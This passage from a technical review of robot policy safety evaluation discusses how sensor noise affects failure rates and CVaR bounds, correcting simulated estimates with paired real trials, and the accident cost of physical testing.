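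| Uniform noise | Failed episodes | Cost over 100 | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 2.1% | 29.3 | 21.7 |
| Actuators, 0.10 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 29.3 | 21.7 |
| Sensors, 0.05 | 25.2% | 8.2% | 26.1 | 3.6 |
| Sensors, 0.10 | 48.3% | 13.1% | 36.0 | 1.8 |

(As reported by GS and colleagues.)

Actuator noise had almost no effect, but sensor noise of 0.05 raised the failure rate to 25%. The share of episodes over the cost budget almost quadrupled, yet the mean cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1, so an evaluator who tracked only the mean would have concluded that the noise made the robot slightly safer. The tail quantile at α = 0.05 was below 100 without noise and above 100 with it. The published figures don't show whether CVaR also rose, because they allow a value between 29 and 293 without noise and between 82 and 261 with it.

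On a task with a simulated car, GS and colleagues also changed mass and friction by up to 25%, randomized the dynamics, delayed the robot's actions and altered the layout. When mass and friction changed, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 4.6% to 5.3% of episodes, so it narrowly missed certification each time. Some changes helped: a delay of five steps reduced the PPO policy's failure rate from 19.5% to 12.4%.

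Several choices limit what a pass means. The evaluation used a cost budget of 100, although training had limited the mean cost to 25. With a budget of 25, the average upper bound on the failure rate across nine small adversarial disturbances was 48% for the PointGoal1 policy and 80% for the other passing policy, a simulated Ant. With a budget of 100, both averages were about 3%.

The noise levels are also widely spaced and aren't tied to measurements from a real robot. On PointGoal1, the failure rate jumped from 3% to 25% between the lowest two levels of sensor noise, and no level in between was tested, so we don't know how much noise the policy can tolerate. Adversarial sensor disturbances of 0.06 left the failure rate at 2.9%, while random noise of 0.05 did far more harm. An effective adversary should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, so either the two scales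 differ or the attack was weak.

Near the 5% threshold, chance partly determines which conditions the map shows as safe. The car policy failed certification without noise, with 460 failures in 10,000 episodes, but passed with Gaussian actuator noise of 0.05 and 0.10, with 444 and 435 failures. GS and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing in a real deployment. Until then, its certificates cover only the conditions the evaluator simulated.

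### Combining real and simulated trials

An evaluator can use a few real trials to correct the average of many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* takes this approach. Each of n real trials has a simulated counterpart with matching starting conditions. Let R_i and S_i be the two results for pair i, and let S′_j be the results of N further simulated trials. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

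$$\widehat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-S_i).$$

The second term estimates the simulator's average error, and subtracting S_i removes the variation that the real and simulated versions of a trial share. When N is large, the final estimate's error depends on how much the differences R_i − S_i vary, so the simulation helps only if they vary less than the real results. Abuelsamen reports that the method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when real and simulated results are highly correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero.

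A high correlation between simulated and real results is not guaranteed. Abuelsamen cites one policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 on the real arm. The simulator underestimated this policy's success rate, so a safety bound based on simulated failures would probably be valid but too loose to be useful.

The method estimates mean performance, and apparently nobody has tested a version for CVaR on robots. Such a version is mathematically possible, because the earlier bound on CVaR at a fixed threshold w requires only the mean of the overshoot (C − w)₊. An evaluator could estimate that mean by replacing each result with its overshoot.

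Rare accidents make this extension unreliable, though. Suppose a cable snags in 1% of real episodes at a cost of 1,000, the simulator has no cables, and all other episodes, real and simulated, have zero cost. In 50 paired trials, there is a 61% chance that no snag occurs. Every difference is then zero, and so are the correction and its estimated error. The combined estimate looks perfectly precise, although the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Using the 50 real trials alone reflects the uncertainty better, because they are consistent with up to 5.8% of episodes having a cost.

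### The cost of dangerous trials

Physical trials take hardware time and can cause damage. Abuelsamen reports that AutoEval, an automated evaluation system, completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, 1,197 trials would take about 34 hours. It is harder to decide how much damage to accept in order to measure the damage a policy causes.

For policy C, estimating CVaR with a standard error of 10% takes 9,900 random trials, about 99 of which end in an accident of maximum severity. Directed sampling reduces the number of trials much more than the number of accidents. In the earlier example, where all the danger is near staircases, 100 trials there give the same precision, but about 50 of them end in a fall.

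A test that allows no violations does much less damage, because the evaluator can stop at the first one, so each policy causes at most one accident. Policy C would have its first after 100 trials on average. The evaluator learns less, since a single accident shows that the policy failed but gives only a rough idea of its CVaR. On hardware this is usually worthwhile, because the purpose is to keep a dangerous policy out of use, and a precise estimate of the danger rarely justifies another 98 accidents.

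Accidents can also change the distribution that later trials come from, because an arm repaired after a fall may have more play in its joints or a slightly different camera angle. If it does, the evaluator must either discard the earlier trials or accept a bound whose assumptions no longer hold.

Deliberately sampling dangerous episodes is unacceptable at any sample size when a person could be hurt. An evaluator can use a crash-test dummy, pad the robot or reduce its speed, but each substitute changes the cost distribution. With a dummy, for example, uncertainty about how well the simulator matches reality is replaced by uncertainty about how well the dummy represents a person. An operator can also stop the robot just before a collision, but the recorded cost of that episode will then be too low, and the missing costs will be those in the tail. The evaluator should therefore count every such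 stop as a violation and, when estimating CVaR, assign it the highest cost that the collision could have had.
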